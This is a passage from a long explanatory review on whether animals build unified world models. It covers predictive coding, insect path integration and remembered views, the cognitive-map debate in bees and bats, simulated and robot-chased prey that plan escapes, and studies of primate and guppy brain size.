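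Expectations about sequences have been harder to find in the visual cortex. To test for them, researchers repeatedly show an animal the sequence AAAB, so that it learns to expect the B even though it differs from the images before it. On rare occasions they show AAAA instead, and the last image breaks the learned pattern even though it matches the images before it. A neuron that signals prediction errors should respond to this unexpected fourth A, whereas one whose response only weakens with repetition should respond to the B.

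Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos reviewed such experiments in *Predictive coding* (2025). Brain imaging had found that both sensory and higher areas respond when the pattern is violated, but recordings of neurons firing showed genuine prediction errors emerging in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Westerberg, Bastos and colleagues recorded from mice and monkeys and found that neurons in visual areas fired strongly at the expected B, while the unexpected A drew responses mainly in higher areas. This counts against versions of the theory in which every level of the visual system sends its own errors upwards.

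The two sets of findings are compatible if a mouse's visual cortex predicts the effects of running while higher areas predict sequences. "Prediction error" would then refer to several mechanisms. *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing* (Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues, 2025) proposed presenting mice and primates with surprises in sequences, unexpected omissions and mismatches with the animal's own movement, to test whether all three engage the same circuits.

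Outside mammals, most of the evidence concerns particular circuits. Jékely and colleagues describe an example in flies, which send a copy of the command for a voluntary turn to cells in the visual system, where it suppresses the cells' response to the turn. Such findings show that animals with very different brains use prediction, but not that prediction is their brains' main function.

### Can any result count against it?

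Critics object that predictive processing can accommodate almost any result. If neurons respond weakly to an expected image, a supporter can say the prediction cancelled the input. If they respond strongly, the supporter can say the brain trusted that input more and raised k. Unless the theory fixes k before the experiment, neither result counts against it. Bowers and Davis (2012) made a similar complaint about Bayesian theories more broadly in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*.

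Friston replies that the free-energy principle is mathematical, so nobody should expect to falsify it, and that experiments test particular theories of how brains implement it. This reply works for theories as definite as Rao and Ballard's, which specify where errors should appear and which way they should travel, and the experiments with sequences show that results can conflict with such a theory. But the reply also means that evidence for one circuit isn't evidence for the general principle. And if the principle is compatible with every kind of brain, it can't explain why some animals evolved a unified model and others didn't.

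*Life, mind, agency* (2022), a commentary on Friston's work, makes the related complaint that proponents of his theory have not convincingly connected minimizing free energy with evolutionary fitness. An animal that sat in a dark, quiet hole would have very predictable sensations, but it would starve. The usual answer is that animals inherit an expectation of being fed, so hunger counts as a prediction error.

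That answer leaves open where the expectation came from. In *What Predictive Brains Inherit*, Gómez-Sena points out that a predictive model cannot run until something supplies its hypotheses, initial beliefs, available actions and standard for judging outcomes. He attributes these to evolution, which tests them through the deaths of animals. Learning tests ideas within one lifetime, and internal rehearsal tests them using only a little energy. On his account, complex movement requires an animal to integrate information and compensate for delays, but not to have any particular neural architecture.

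### Many predictors or one model

The error formula shows why prediction alone does not unify an animal's estimates. The forager that finds a stone in the gap on its way to feed might have two predictors, one for feeding and one for fleeing. Each has its own estimate of how easy the gap is to pass, from 0 to 1, and both estimates start at 1. On the feeding trip, the forager finds the gap impassable, which counts as a sensed value of 0. With k = 0.5, the feeding estimate falls to 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 1) = 0.5. The fleeing estimate stays at 1 because the fleeing predictor made no prediction on that trip, so there was no error to correct.

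Both predictors follow the rule perfectly, and each would eventually become accurate. But to use its first discovery for both behaviours, the forager needs a single estimate that it can update while feeding and use when fleeing. Predictive processing allows a shared estimate like this but does not require one.

Selection could favour a shared estimate when several behaviours depend on the same changeable facts. If six behaviours use the gap and each has its own predictor, all six predictors must detect the stone, and one may first do so while a predator is chasing the animal. A shared estimate has to be updated only once, though a mistake in it would affect all six behaviours. By contrast, a cricket has little to gain from sharing the timing of its chirps with the circuits that control its digestion.

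Animals also have only one body, which limits how many things they can do at once. Merker notes that the roughly 20 billion neurons in the human cortex can affect behaviour only through about 100,000 motor neurons, and argues that the brain needs a single best estimate of its circumstances to act coherently. This bottleneck is good evidence that the brain must settle on compatible movements, but weaker evidence for a single model, since separate predictions could lead to different possible actions that then compete for control of the muscles.

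The stable scene that Merker describes would not be enough for the forager. Correcting for eye and head turns lets the animal keep track of the directions of things around it, but the stone is out of sight when the shadow passes. To avoid the stone, the forager also needs a lasting record of where it is and how the gap connects the seeds to the burrow.

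## Navigation by one map or by several separate guides

A lasting record of the stone, the gap and the burrow would be part of a cognitive map, a stored layout of places that lets an animal take new routes, including shortcuts. Many behaviours involve going somewhere, so a cognitive map is a natural place to look for a unified model. But some animals travel long distances, and even take shortcuts, without a stored layout.

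### Adding up movements

Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. If move i covers a distance dᵢ in a direction θᵢ, measured clockwise from north, the animal's position relative to its starting point is

east = Σ dᵢ sin θᵢ  north = Σ dᵢ cos θᵢ

The way home is the same vector reversed. Suppose an ant leaves its nest, wanders until it finds a seed, and then heads back.

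| Movement | Position afterwards | Direct distance to nest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m east | 20 m east | 20 m |
| 50 m north | 20 m east, 50 m north | 54 m |
| 10 m east | 30 m east, 50 m north | 58 m |
| 10 m south (finds seed) | 30 m east, 40 m north | 50 m |
| 30 m towards nest | 12 m east, 16 m north | 20 m |
| 20 m towards nest | At nest | 0 m |

The ant walked 90 metres to the seed but needs only 50 to return, and it doesn't have to recognize anything along the way. But errors accumulate. If its compass is off by 5 degrees on the way back, it will miss the nest by more than 4 metres.

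Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* rely heavily on this method. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the ants get their direction from the light of the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind, and their distance from counting steps and from the ground moving past their eyes. The sum returns to zero only when the ant enters its nest. If an experimenter moves an ant from a feeder to the nest entrance, it runs away from the nest in the direction that would have led there from the feeder, even though it is among its nestmates and the smell of the nest.

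In flies, a ring of neurons tracks direction, with each part of the ring representing one heading. Neighbouring neurons excite one another while inhibition quiets the rest, so only one spot on the ring is active at a time. When the fly turns, other neurons move the spot around the ring, and a 90-degree turn moves it a quarter of the way. In 2015, Seelig and Jayaraman recorded this activity in flies walking on a ball. The spot followed visible landmarks, and in darkness it still turned with the fly but gradually drifted.

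Related circuits in bees may calculate the whole sum. Webb (2019), in *The internal maps of insects*, describes a model that stores the distance travelled in each heading separately. With four headings, the ant in the table would have 50 metres stored for north, 30 for east, 10 for south and none for west when it found the seed. Opposite headings cancel, which leaves 40 metres north and 30 east. Any behaviour that needs a direction could use such a circuit, but neither the ring nor the distance stores contain a layout of places.

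### Shortcuts without a map

An ant can also remember the vector it had reached at a food site and use it as a target later. It steers along the difference between the two:

direction to travel = stored vector − current vector

This rule produces shortcuts. Voegeli and colleagues trained ants to visit feeder A, 4.5 metres from the nest along one channel, and feeder B, 5.7 metres along another channel at 45 degrees to the first. The walls hid everything except a strip of sky. The team then removed the feeders and let each ant search a side channel that began at A. If A lies straight ahead of the nest, its vector is (0, 4.5) and B's is about (4.0, 4.0). An ant at A that switched its target to B should go 4 metres sideways and half a metre back, and the side channel ran in nearly that direction.

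Of the 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on B's side of the starting point, while 17 ants that knew only feeder A split almost evenly. A narrow view of the sky distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. The ants concentrated their search closer to where the distorted compass would have placed B than to B's true position, which is good evidence that they were using path integration.

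Shortcuts have been the standard evidence for cognitive maps since 1948, when the psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term to explain how rats chose new routes in a maze. Miller (2021), in *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*, points out that Tolman's rats could see a beacon above the target. The ants took shortcuts without a beacon, but they did not need a map to do so either.

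### Remembered views

Insects also remember what places look like. According to Webb, an insect stores wide, low-resolution images while path integration leads it along a route. On later trips, it turns until the view ahead best matches one of the stored images, then moves in that direction. It doesn't need to know where it saw each image or which comes next. Views change little over short distances, so the method can also work from nearby places the insect has never visited.

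On Webb's account, these guides would become a map if the insect attached coordinates to the views it remembers. It could then work out its own position from a familiar hill and calculate the way to any place whose position it had stored. Without coordinates, the insect can use a familiar view only to choose which way to go.

Carrying an animal to a new starting point is a better test for a map than checking whether it takes shortcuts, because path integration doesn't track the journey if the animal travels in a closed box.

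| What the animal uses | Shortcut between two food sites it knows | After a ride in a box to a familiar place |
|---|---|---|
| Path integration and stored vectors | Yes | Sets off in the wrong direction |
| Remembered views | Only if the start resembles a view it learned while facing the goal | Goes the way it was facing when it learned the view |
| Cognitive map | Yes | Can head for any place on the map |

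### What displaced bees do

*The cognitive map debate in insects* (Dhein, 2023) describes a decades-long dispute over whether insects navigate by a map. The biologist Randolf Menzel has long argued that honeybees have one, while Rüdiger Wehner, who studied desert ants, argued that insects don't need one.

Menzel's main evidence, described in *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* (2019), comes from bees that his team caught and moved. The team trained bees to visit a feeder several hundred metres from the hive, caught them as they left the feeder, and carried them in a dark box to another part of the area they had explored. The team then tracked their flights by radar. Each bee first flew the vector that would have taken it home from the feeder, then searched for a while. Finally, it flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, although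 it could see neither when it began that last flight.

Path integration explains the first flight, and remembered views might explain a direct flight to the hive. The flights to the feeder are harder to explain because, as Webb acknowledges, the bees had no reason to learn a route there from that part of the landscape. A bee with a map could recognize where it was and find its course by subtracting that position from the feeder's.

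In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) showed that an artificial network with path integration and a set of independent landmark memories could take shortcuts without a map. They suggested that the displaced bees were compromising between a view that pointed towards the hive and a stored vector that pointed towards the feeder. Webb objects that this would require a bee to act on its memories for going home and for finding food at the same time, which the simplest version of the separate-guides theory doesn't allow.

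But some results from the same kind of experiment are hard to explain with the map theory. When researchers caught bees leaving the hive, presumably to get food, and released them elsewhere, the bees did not fly directly to the feeder. Other bees had just learned of a feeder from another bee's waggle dance, a movement that signals the distance and direction of food. When researchers moved these bees, they flew the distance and direction the dance had indicated, even over familiar ground where that led to the wrong place.

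In 2014, Cheeseman, Menzel and colleagues tried to separate the effect of landmarks from that of the sun compass. They anaesthetized bees, which shifted the bees' internal clocks and misaligned their sun compass. The bees still found their way home, which the team attributed to a map. Critics including Webb and Thomas Collett replied that familiar views could have guided the bees home directly. If a bee can recognize a view well enough to find its place on a map, it is hard to rule out that the view alone guides it.

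Some evidence does link bees' views to their compass. On overcast days, bees danced in the correct direction for a feeder, apparently by remembering how the landscape lined up with the sun. In a later experiment, researchers moved bees to a landscape rotated relative to the one they knew. Under cloud, the bees found a feeder there and danced as if the old alignment still held. This shows that a view can supply a direction, but a map also needs distances, which these experiments didn't test.

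In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023), Menzel gives a more detailed account of what the bees remember. He describes a network of places, each with a remembered aerial view tied to compass directions, and argues that bees following a dance recall the landscape they expect to see. A well-known experiment seemed to support this, because bees ignored dances that advertised food in the middle of a lake, as though they had looked up the location and found it implausible. But Webb notes that in a more recent repetition, bees did leave the hive to search for such food.

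### What displaced ants do

Experiments with ants favour separate guides more clearly. Andel and Wehner took ants that had just reached the nest and put them back on their familiar route. The ants walked home again by following the views, while their path integrators kept running and built up a vector pointing the opposite way. When the experimenters then moved the ants to unfamiliar ground, the ants followed that vector. The familiar landmarks had led them home but hadn't corrected their record of where they were. A robot that builds a map normally makes that correction whenever it recognizes a place.

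Wehner and others propose that ants combine their guides according to how reliable each one is. In a simple version, the ant's direction is

direction = w₁ × (path-integration direction) + w₂ × (view direction)

where each direction is an arrow of length 1 and the weights w₁ and w₂ reflect reliability. If path integration points west with a weight of 3 and the view points south with a weight of 1, the ant walks about 18 degrees south of west. Near the nest, path integration becomes a less reliable guide to direction because the remaining vector is short. If its weight falls to 1, the ant walks southwest. This explains why ants pay more attention to the landmarks around the nest as they get closer to it, without assuming that the ants have placed those landmarks on a map.

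The same rule makes a wrong prediction on unfamiliar ground. Ants have no useful views there, so path integration should dominate. Instead, some ants follow only about half of their home vector before they start searching, especially if they come from cluttered habitats. Webb takes this as a sign that ants expect to see certain views on the way home, even if they haven't linked those views to positions.

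The most direct test would be to teach an insect two feeding places with distinctive surroundings, catch it as it leaves the nest and put it down at one of them. If it went straight to the other, it must have recognized the first place and known where the second was relative to it. Voegeli and colleagues say nobody has done this under well-controlled conditions. Preliminary attempts with desert ants gave negative results.

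Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that bumblebees walking in a laboratory could store several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place to find their way home. The team considers both abilities necessary for a map made of vectors, but having them doesn't show that bees use them to plan routes between arbitrary places. Separate guides explain nearly all the evidence from desert ants, while it is still an open question whether bees use a single map.

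### Place cells, grid cells and compasses in mammals

Biologists have better evidence for maps in mammals, partly because they can record neurons that respond to places. *The Map's Design* (Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone, 2025) reviews this work. Place cells, in a brain region called the hippocampus, become active when the animal is in a particular spot. Different cells respond to different spots, so together they indicate where the animal is. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each respond at many spots arranged in a hexagonal pattern, which may let the brain measure distances and track the animal's position from its own movements.

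Place cells can also represent places where the animal isn't. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, its place cells may briefly fire in the pattern for one of the paths ahead. The rat may be using its map to simulate its options. If so, the map does more than record the rat's current position, which makes it more like a world model.

A single map also needs a compass that gives consistent directions everywhere. Head-direction cells, which respond when an animal faces a particular way, had done this in small laboratory enclosures, but each cell might have preferred a different direction in different parts of a real landscape. In *Head-direction cells as a neural compass in bats navigating outdoors* (2025), Palgi, Ray and colleagues tested this by recording from six Egyptian fruit bats flying around Latham Island, off East Africa.

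Cliffs and boulders let the bats see only part of the island at any moment, but the 97 head-direction cells the team identified generally kept the same preferred direction across the island, including over areas new to the bat, whether or not the Moon and stars were visible. The preferences drifted during the first few nights and then settled, which suggests that the bats were learning the island's landmarks. However, Latham Island is only about 350 metres long, and wild fruit bats travel much farther.

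An animal can have several maps instead of a single one, and those maps may not agree over a large area. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* (2024) describes homing pigeons as having a mosaic of maps that operate over different distances and depend on the hippocampus to different degrees.

### Shortcuts by wild fruit bats

Two teams published evidence in 2020 that wild Egyptian fruit bats navigate by cognitive maps. Toledo, Shohami and colleagues tracked 172 bats in Israel's Hula Valley over four years and mapped the fruit trees there (*Cognitive map–based navigation in wild bats*, 2020). Harten, Katz and colleagues fitted GPS devices to 22 young bats before their first flights and followed them for months.

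Toledo and colleagues found that bats rarely searched at random. They flew long, straight paths to particular trees, and often took shortcuts between places they had reached only from elsewhere. Shohami (2021), in *How does the bat find the tree?*, reports that these shortcuts were as straight as the bats' other flights, and that one bat took a new one more than five months after tracking began. Bats following a chain of landmarks would probably have zigzagged. The team used simulations and analyses of the flight paths to rule out other explanations, and moved some bats to new starting points.

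Bats in the Hula Valley study could have flown some of the "new" routes before they were fitted with trackers. Harten and colleagues avoided this problem because they had each young bat's complete flight history. According to the blog post *Bats with maps?*, they counted a flight as a shortcut only if at least half of it was more than 100 metres from anywhere the bat had been. They recorded 246 shortcuts and direct returns from unfamiliar areas. The bats headed towards their targets from the start of these flights.

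| Simpler explanation | Evidence against it in the young bats |
|---|---|
| Random search | Simulated random flights reproduced hardly any of the shortcuts |
| Smell | Wind direction made no difference to how straight the bats flew |
| Echolocation | It detects a large tree only from within about 50 metres |
| Path integration | The bats didn't make the errors it would cause, and many shortcuts neither began nor ended at the roost |

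Long-range vision is harder to exclude because the young bats lived around Tel Aviv, where tall buildings are visible from far away. Harten and colleagues filmed the view from a drone at the heights the bats usually reached, but Miller thinks distant beacons could still explain some flights. A bat would be using a map if it worked out its position from the towers, but not if it just flew towards one near its goal.

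Other experiments make the beacon explanation less likely. *Thinking of Oneself as Someone* (2026) discusses fruit bats that researchers carried to a crater outside their home range. The bats had to leave the crater before they could take their bearings from hills and the lights of settlements, and then they flew directly home. *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats* (2024) reports that after researchers moved Kuhl's pipistrelles, a much smaller species, the bats could use echolocation alone to work out where they were and fly several kilometres home. Echolocation has a short range, so these bats couldn't have detected a beacon at home.

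The bat studies are much stronger evidence for a map than the ants' shortcuts, because the bats could start from new places and choose among many goals. The studies show that bats connect many places, but since most of the flights were to food or to the roost, they don't show that bats also connect many behaviours.

### Conditions that reward a map

When an animal has many places to visit, a map may take less memory than separate routes, but so may a set of stored vectors. An animal that learned a separate route between every pair of 20 fruit trees would need 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 routes, whereas a map needs only 20 positions. Twenty stored vectors would also be enough as long as path integration stayed accurate, so having many destinations isn't enough to make a map worthwhile.

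A map has a clearer advantage when an animal has to find its way from a new starting point. Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone imagine a squirrel that loses track of its heading while dodging a predator. Path integration can no longer lead it back to its apple tree, but a map can, once the squirrel recognizes some landmarks. An ant that always starts from its nest and crosses open ground needs this ability less often.

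Blocked routes also favour a map, or at least a record of which places connect. The forager whose gap is blocked by a stone gains little from a vector that points straight at the rock wall. Webb suggests that insects like bees and desert ants can do without such a record because few obstacles stand between them and home, while primates may have needed one in dense forest. *Wild cognition* reports that chacma baboons and bearded capuchins keep to networks of routes, whereas African elephants and Egyptian fruit bats take new paths through areas they know. An animal can use a network to plan a detour even if it can't calculate a straight shortcut.

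Fruit bats' goals change often, because the trees stay in place but some fruit at unpredictable times. Lourie, Shamay and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial memory obviates following behaviour in an information centre*, proposed that bats learn from cues in the roost that a fruit has ripened, then fly to trees they remember. To test this, they introduced bats smeared with fruit into a roost, and concluded that the others didn't need to follow a knowledgeable bat. A map is useful here because what a bat learns in the roost can change where it flies that night, though a smell might simply make the bat choose a different stored destination.

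Animals that store food face a similar problem, since they have to return to many hiding places from different directions. Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone report that, under identical conditions, tufted titmice, which store food, had about a third more place cells in the front of the hippocampus than zebra finches, which don't. But the two species differ in many other ways, and this is only one comparison.

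## Predators, rivals and companions

A map of trees and hiding places stays useful for months, but predators, rivals and companions move around and react to what an animal does. An animal that could predict these reactions might make better choices, so biologists have proposed that both predators and social life favoured the evolution of planning and larger brains.

### Longer sight on land

Vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago. Water scatters and absorbs much more light than air does, so the move let them see for kilometres instead of metres, according to *From water to land*. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) puts the increase at about a hundredfold. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so an animal that sees 100 times farther can survey a million times as much space. *Neuroscience needs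 evolution* gives the same figure.

Seeing farther also gives an animal more time to respond. If a predator approaches at 2 metres per second, prey that first sees it from 2 metres away has one second, while prey that sees it from 200 metres away has 100 seconds. One second is enough only for a reflex. In fish, a neuron called the Mauthner cell triggers a very fast escape. Amphibians kept this neuron, but reptiles, birds and mammals do not have it.

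Time alone might not make planning worthwhile, because on a bare plain the best escape may be the same every time. Mugan and MacIver suspected that obstacles mattered too, because obstacles create several possible routes, and the best one depends on what the predator does next.

### Simulated prey that planned or followed habits

Mugan and MacIver tested this with simulated animals on a 15-by-15 grid. The prey had to reach a safe square at least 14 moves away. The predator was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey three-quarters of the time and moved at random for the rest.

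Before each move, a planning prey simulated sequences of its own moves and the predator's likely replies, and favoured moves that tended to lead to safety. Mugan and MacIver let it simulate between 1 and 5,000 states each time. With four directions to choose from, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves, so even with 5,000 states it could look only about six moves ahead.

When the predator was out of sight, the planner kept track of where it might be. Suppose the prey is behind a boulder, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the predator is to the left and a 30 per cent chance that it is to the right. The prey has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if it runs past the side where the predator isn't, and a 20 per cent chance if it runs past the side where the predator is. Its chances are then

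running right: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69  
running left: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

The prey should run right. But if it then glimpses the predator on the right, its chance of surviving there falls to 0.2 and its chance on the left rises to 0.9, so a planner would turn left.

A prey that acted by habit could not do this. It picked a route from a library of routes that planning prey had followed to safety, favouring those that had worked best before, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

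One set of simulations represented open water, with no obstacles and a prey that could see between one and five squares ahead. Another represented land, where only obstacles limited the view. Mugan and MacIver measured clutter by its entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of squares that are blocked. H is 0 on an empty grid and would reach 1 if half the squares were blocked. The most cluttered grids had an entropy of 0.9, which means that about 32 per cent of the squares were blocked.

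| Simulated setting | Routes that led to safety | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|---|
| Open water, any visual range | Similar each time, mostly along the edges | No clear difference |
| Land, entropy 0 to 0.3 | Similar each time | No clear difference |
| Land, entropy 0.4 to 0.6 | Varied with the predator's moves | Planning clearly better |
| Land, entropy 0.7 to 0.9 | Similar each time | No clear difference |

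In open water, prey that planned benefited more from simulating extra states when they could see farther. But prey that relied on habit did as well as those that planned with 5,000 states, because they could copy the planners' usual route along the edge. Planning had its largest advantage on land with moderate clutter, where 8 to 15 per cent of the squares were blocked. There, prey that planned hid behind obstacles and drew the predator away from their route.

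This advantage also depended on seeing far. In Mugan and MacIver's grids with the most varied routes, planners whose view was limited to five squares or fewer survived no more often than habit-followers with an unrestricted view. The grids that favoured planning resembled savannas, with open ground between clumps of cover. Most underwater habitats are either more open, like midwater, or more densely cluttered, like coral reefs.

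The main limitation of the study is that Mugan and MacIver gave the prey a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. A real animal has to learn or inherit both. The simulations therefore show how much a good model helps an animal that already has one, but not how such a model arises or whether a crude early version would have helped.

The habit-followers were also less flexible than a model-free learner has to be. Such a learner could turn left whenever it saw the predator on the right, without predicting anything, so part of the planners' advantage may have come from reacting during the run rather than from planning. The prey used its model only to reach safety, so the results don't show whether feeding or courtship would have used the same model.

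### Did planning evolve when vertebrates came ashore?

Osvath and Johansson (2024), in *A short natural history of mental time travels*, find little sign in living amphibians that the first land vertebrates changed quickly, as they should have if seeing far was enough to make planning evolve. Amphibians' hippocampi differ little from those of fish, and their cerebella, which help predict the results of movement, are smaller than those of the lobe-finned fish most closely related to land vertebrates. Many fish have mental maps that let them take new routes, so such maps probably evolved before vertebrates moved onto land.

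Osvath and Johansson think amphibians had little use for long-range plans because they could not travel far from water. About 60 million years after the move to land, the common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals had waterproof skin and eggs that could hatch on land. Reptiles have larger hippocampi than amphibians and seem to learn about places in more ways. Warm-bloodedness, which evolved separately in birds and mammals, brought a bigger change. Warm-blooded animals have at least 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same size and use about 20 times as much energy.

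On this account, planning spread mainly because it helped warm-blooded animals find enough food. Mugan and MacIver allow for something similar. They suggest that early mammals may first have used smell to plan routes around stable dangers and food sources, such as a predator's den or an insect nest, and only later planned around moving animals. They also suggest that cold-blooded animals' brains may be too slow or too small to plan well, which would explain why reptiles see far but show less evidence of planning.

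The move to land also happened only once in vertebrate history, so it provides a single observation. Birds and mammals evolved warm-bloodedness separately, but both inherited life on land, so they can't show whether warm-bloodedness or life on land mattered more. Among invertebrates, Mugan and MacIver find the best evidence of planning in jumping spiders and in cephalopods such as octopuses, both of which see far more sharply than most of their relatives. These cases support a link between good eyesight and planning, but octopuses live in water, where even sharp eyes can't see far.

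### Mice that evade a robot

MacIver and others later tested the effect of clutter on live animals. In *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* (2024), Lai, Espinosa and colleagues trained mice to cross a six-sided arena 2.34 metres wide for a drink of water. A wheeled robot chased any mouse in its view and blasted it with air when it came within 32 centimetres. Eight mice faced the robot among obstacles with an entropy of 0.5, and two faced it in an open arena.

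In the open, the mice ran fast along the walls. Among obstacles, their routes were longer and more varied, and they paused more often. A typical mouse's routes fell into about four groups while the robot was there, but into only one after the team removed it. All eight mice sometimes peeked at the robot from behind an obstacle. All eight also "baited" it by letting it see them, retreating towards the entrance until it followed, and then sprinting past it to the water.

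These differences match the simulations, but Lai and colleagues do not claim to have shown planning. A mouse might meet the robot, freeze in fear and then flee along whichever path was open as the robot approached, which would look like baiting. *A simple threat-detection strategy in mice* reports other experiments in which mice seemed to use a simple strategy to tell approaching predators from less threatening sights. The robot was also about a third as fast as the mice, and faster robots in earlier tests tended to produce simpler reactions, such as running along the walls.

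Wild mice use similar tactics on one another. *Catch me if you can* describes black-striped mice near Warsaw that ran into a chamber with a camera while being chased by another mouse, then dodged their pursuer. The researchers call this a "deceptive dodge" and think it may be intentional. But a mouse could learn that a certain dodge works without predicting what its pursuer will see or expect.

Planning in a chase also has to be fast. A mouse running through the robot arena at about 0.76 metres per second crosses an 11-centimetre cell in roughly 150 milliseconds. Espinosa, Wink and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning*, calculated how much planning a computer-controlled agent would need to match two mice that avoided the robot's air blasts in 86 per cent of 230 crossings. A standard planning algorithm had to examine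 175,000 branches at each step, far too many for the time available. An algorithm that considered only useful locations, mainly those on the border between enclosed and open ground, needed about 100. An agent using this algorithm performed about as well as the mice against the real robot.

This weakens the objection that hunted animals have no time to plan, because an animal might need to plan only at a few important places. It doesn't show that mice plan this way. Espinosa and colleagues also gave their agent the positions of the obstacles, which the mice had to learn.

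Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, removed part of this advantage by training an agent that had to learn its own world model, in a component engineers had built for this. The agent crossed a simulated arena safely about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for real mice. But it went more or less directly to the goal and visited only 21 per cent of the arena, while the mice visited 77 per cent, waited near the entrance and usually followed the walls. Two animals with similar survival rates may therefore make decisions in very different ways.

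Han and colleagues then made the agent more cautious by multiplying the penalty for past captures by 200 during learning and by making it avoid actions whose value was uncertain. The overlap between the places the agent and the mice visited rose from 21 to 86 per cent. These changes affected how the agent weighed danger but did not change what its world model was built to predict. The mice's hesitation may likewise come from fear of capture, so it is weak evidence that they have a better world model.

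### Do feeding and fleeing share a map?

Recordings from rats provide more direct evidence. In *Dorsal hippocampus represents locations to avoid as well as locations to approach* (Calvin, Erickson and colleagues, 2025), a robot guarded a food reward and attacked rats that came for it. Earlier work had shown that the hippocampus represents places an animal may be about to approach. Calvin and colleagues found that it also represented the robot's location while a rat hesitated in its nest and just before an approaching rat turned back. After the first attack, some place cells began to respond at the robot's location.

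The same brain region thus represents where food and danger are, as we would expect if feeding and fleeing shared a map. But decoding a location from a rat's neurons doesn't show that the rat uses it to decide what to do, and the same limit applies to probes on artificial networks.

Experiments on escape routes suggest that mice may not keep such a map up to date. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a research institute in London, mice memorize subgoals, or points on the way to a destination, such as the edge of an obstacle. The mice kept running to subgoals that no longer existed, both when escaping and when looking for food. The researchers place this strategy between model-free learning and planning with a full model.

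A mouse that runs to where an obstacle's edge used to be makes the same kind of mistake as the forager that runs at the stone in the gap. The experiments don't show whether escape and foraging share their subgoals. Researchers could find out with the one-changed-fact test, by letting a mouse learn while foraging that the obstacle is gone and then startling it.

### Group size, diet and brain size

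A predator may be nearby for only a minute, but an animal that lives in a group has to deal with the same companions and rivals for years. The psychologist Robin Dunbar has long defended the social brain hypothesis, which is that group living favoured larger brains because animals had to keep track of one another's relationships. The number of pairs grows quickly with group size, from 10 in a group of 5 to 1,225 in a group of 50. A monkey does not need to remember every pair, but it might benefit from knowing that a rival has a powerful ally nearby.

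Researchers usually test the hypothesis by checking whether primates in larger groups have larger brains. In 2017, DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. *Why big brains?* (2021) reports that Powell and colleagues also found brain size to be more strongly and consistently linked to ecology than to social life. In the paper's own analysis, which used an updated family tree, diet appeared in all the best-fitting models for primates, but whole-brain volume was also linked to two measures of social life.

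In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) likewise concluded that both factors mattered, using methods that estimate the effects of adaptation and shared ancestry together. The claim that either diet or group size alone explains primate brain size therefore now looks too strong.

In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) suggest that one reason the results conflict is that studies measure brain size differently. They compared 44 published analyses and found that social life tended to go with absolute brain size and the size of the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, while diet tended to go with brain size relative to the body. The choice of measure can change which of two species ranks higher. For example, a 50-kilogram primate with a 100-gram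 brain has a larger brain than a 5-kilogram primate with a 50-gram brain, but a smaller one relative to its body.

Shultz and Dunbar also found that most social and ecological traits varied together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Their causal analysis suggested that neocortex size predicts group size. If so, a larger brain may have allowed larger groups. The correlation with diet could arise because fruit eaters need good memories to find scattered, seasonal fruit, or because fruit provides enough energy to support a larger brain.

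Relative brain size can also change because body size changes. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) finds that changes in primates' brain size tend to follow changes in body size. During the delay, a lineage whose body had recently shrunk would have a large brain for its size even if selection had not favoured a larger brain. The paper links the later growth of monkeys' and apes' brains to social skills, but because of the delay, a species' relative brain size may not reflect its present way of life.

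The social hypothesis has less support in carnivores. An early study found that species with relatively large brains were more often social, but Finarelli and Flynn showed in 2009 that the trend disappeared when they left out the dog family. One lineage had produced the pattern, as with Felsenstein's two groups of relatives. Bears and the weasel family are mostly solitary, yet have relatively large brains. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* found no link between social life and overall brain size. More social species had a relatively larger cerebrum, which includes the neocortex, but a relatively smaller cerebellum.

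None of these comparisons tests whether social animals have a unified model. A closer test would be to let a monkey see its strongest ally lose a fight, then watch how the monkey behaves towards the ally's rivals in different situations. If the monkey became more cautious at a feeding site and also changed whom it groomed, one discovery would have affected both behaviours.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

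Experiments can establish causes better than comparisons between species. Biologists in Sweden bred guppies, small freshwater fish, for large or small brains relative to their bodies. By the fifth generation, the two groups differed by about 15 per cent in relative brain size and 12 per cent in number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*.

In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) put large-brained and small-brained guppies into six artificial streams with one of their natural predators, the pike cichlid. They counted the survivors every week for five months. Large-brained females had 13.5 per cent higher survival than small-brained females, but brain size made no detectable difference to male survival.

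The females' behaviour may explain part of their advantage. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which is dangerous. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015) found that large-brained females spent less time inspecting a model predator. In pairs they kept farther away from it, and in groups of four they got used to it quickly. The study found no such effect of brain size in males.

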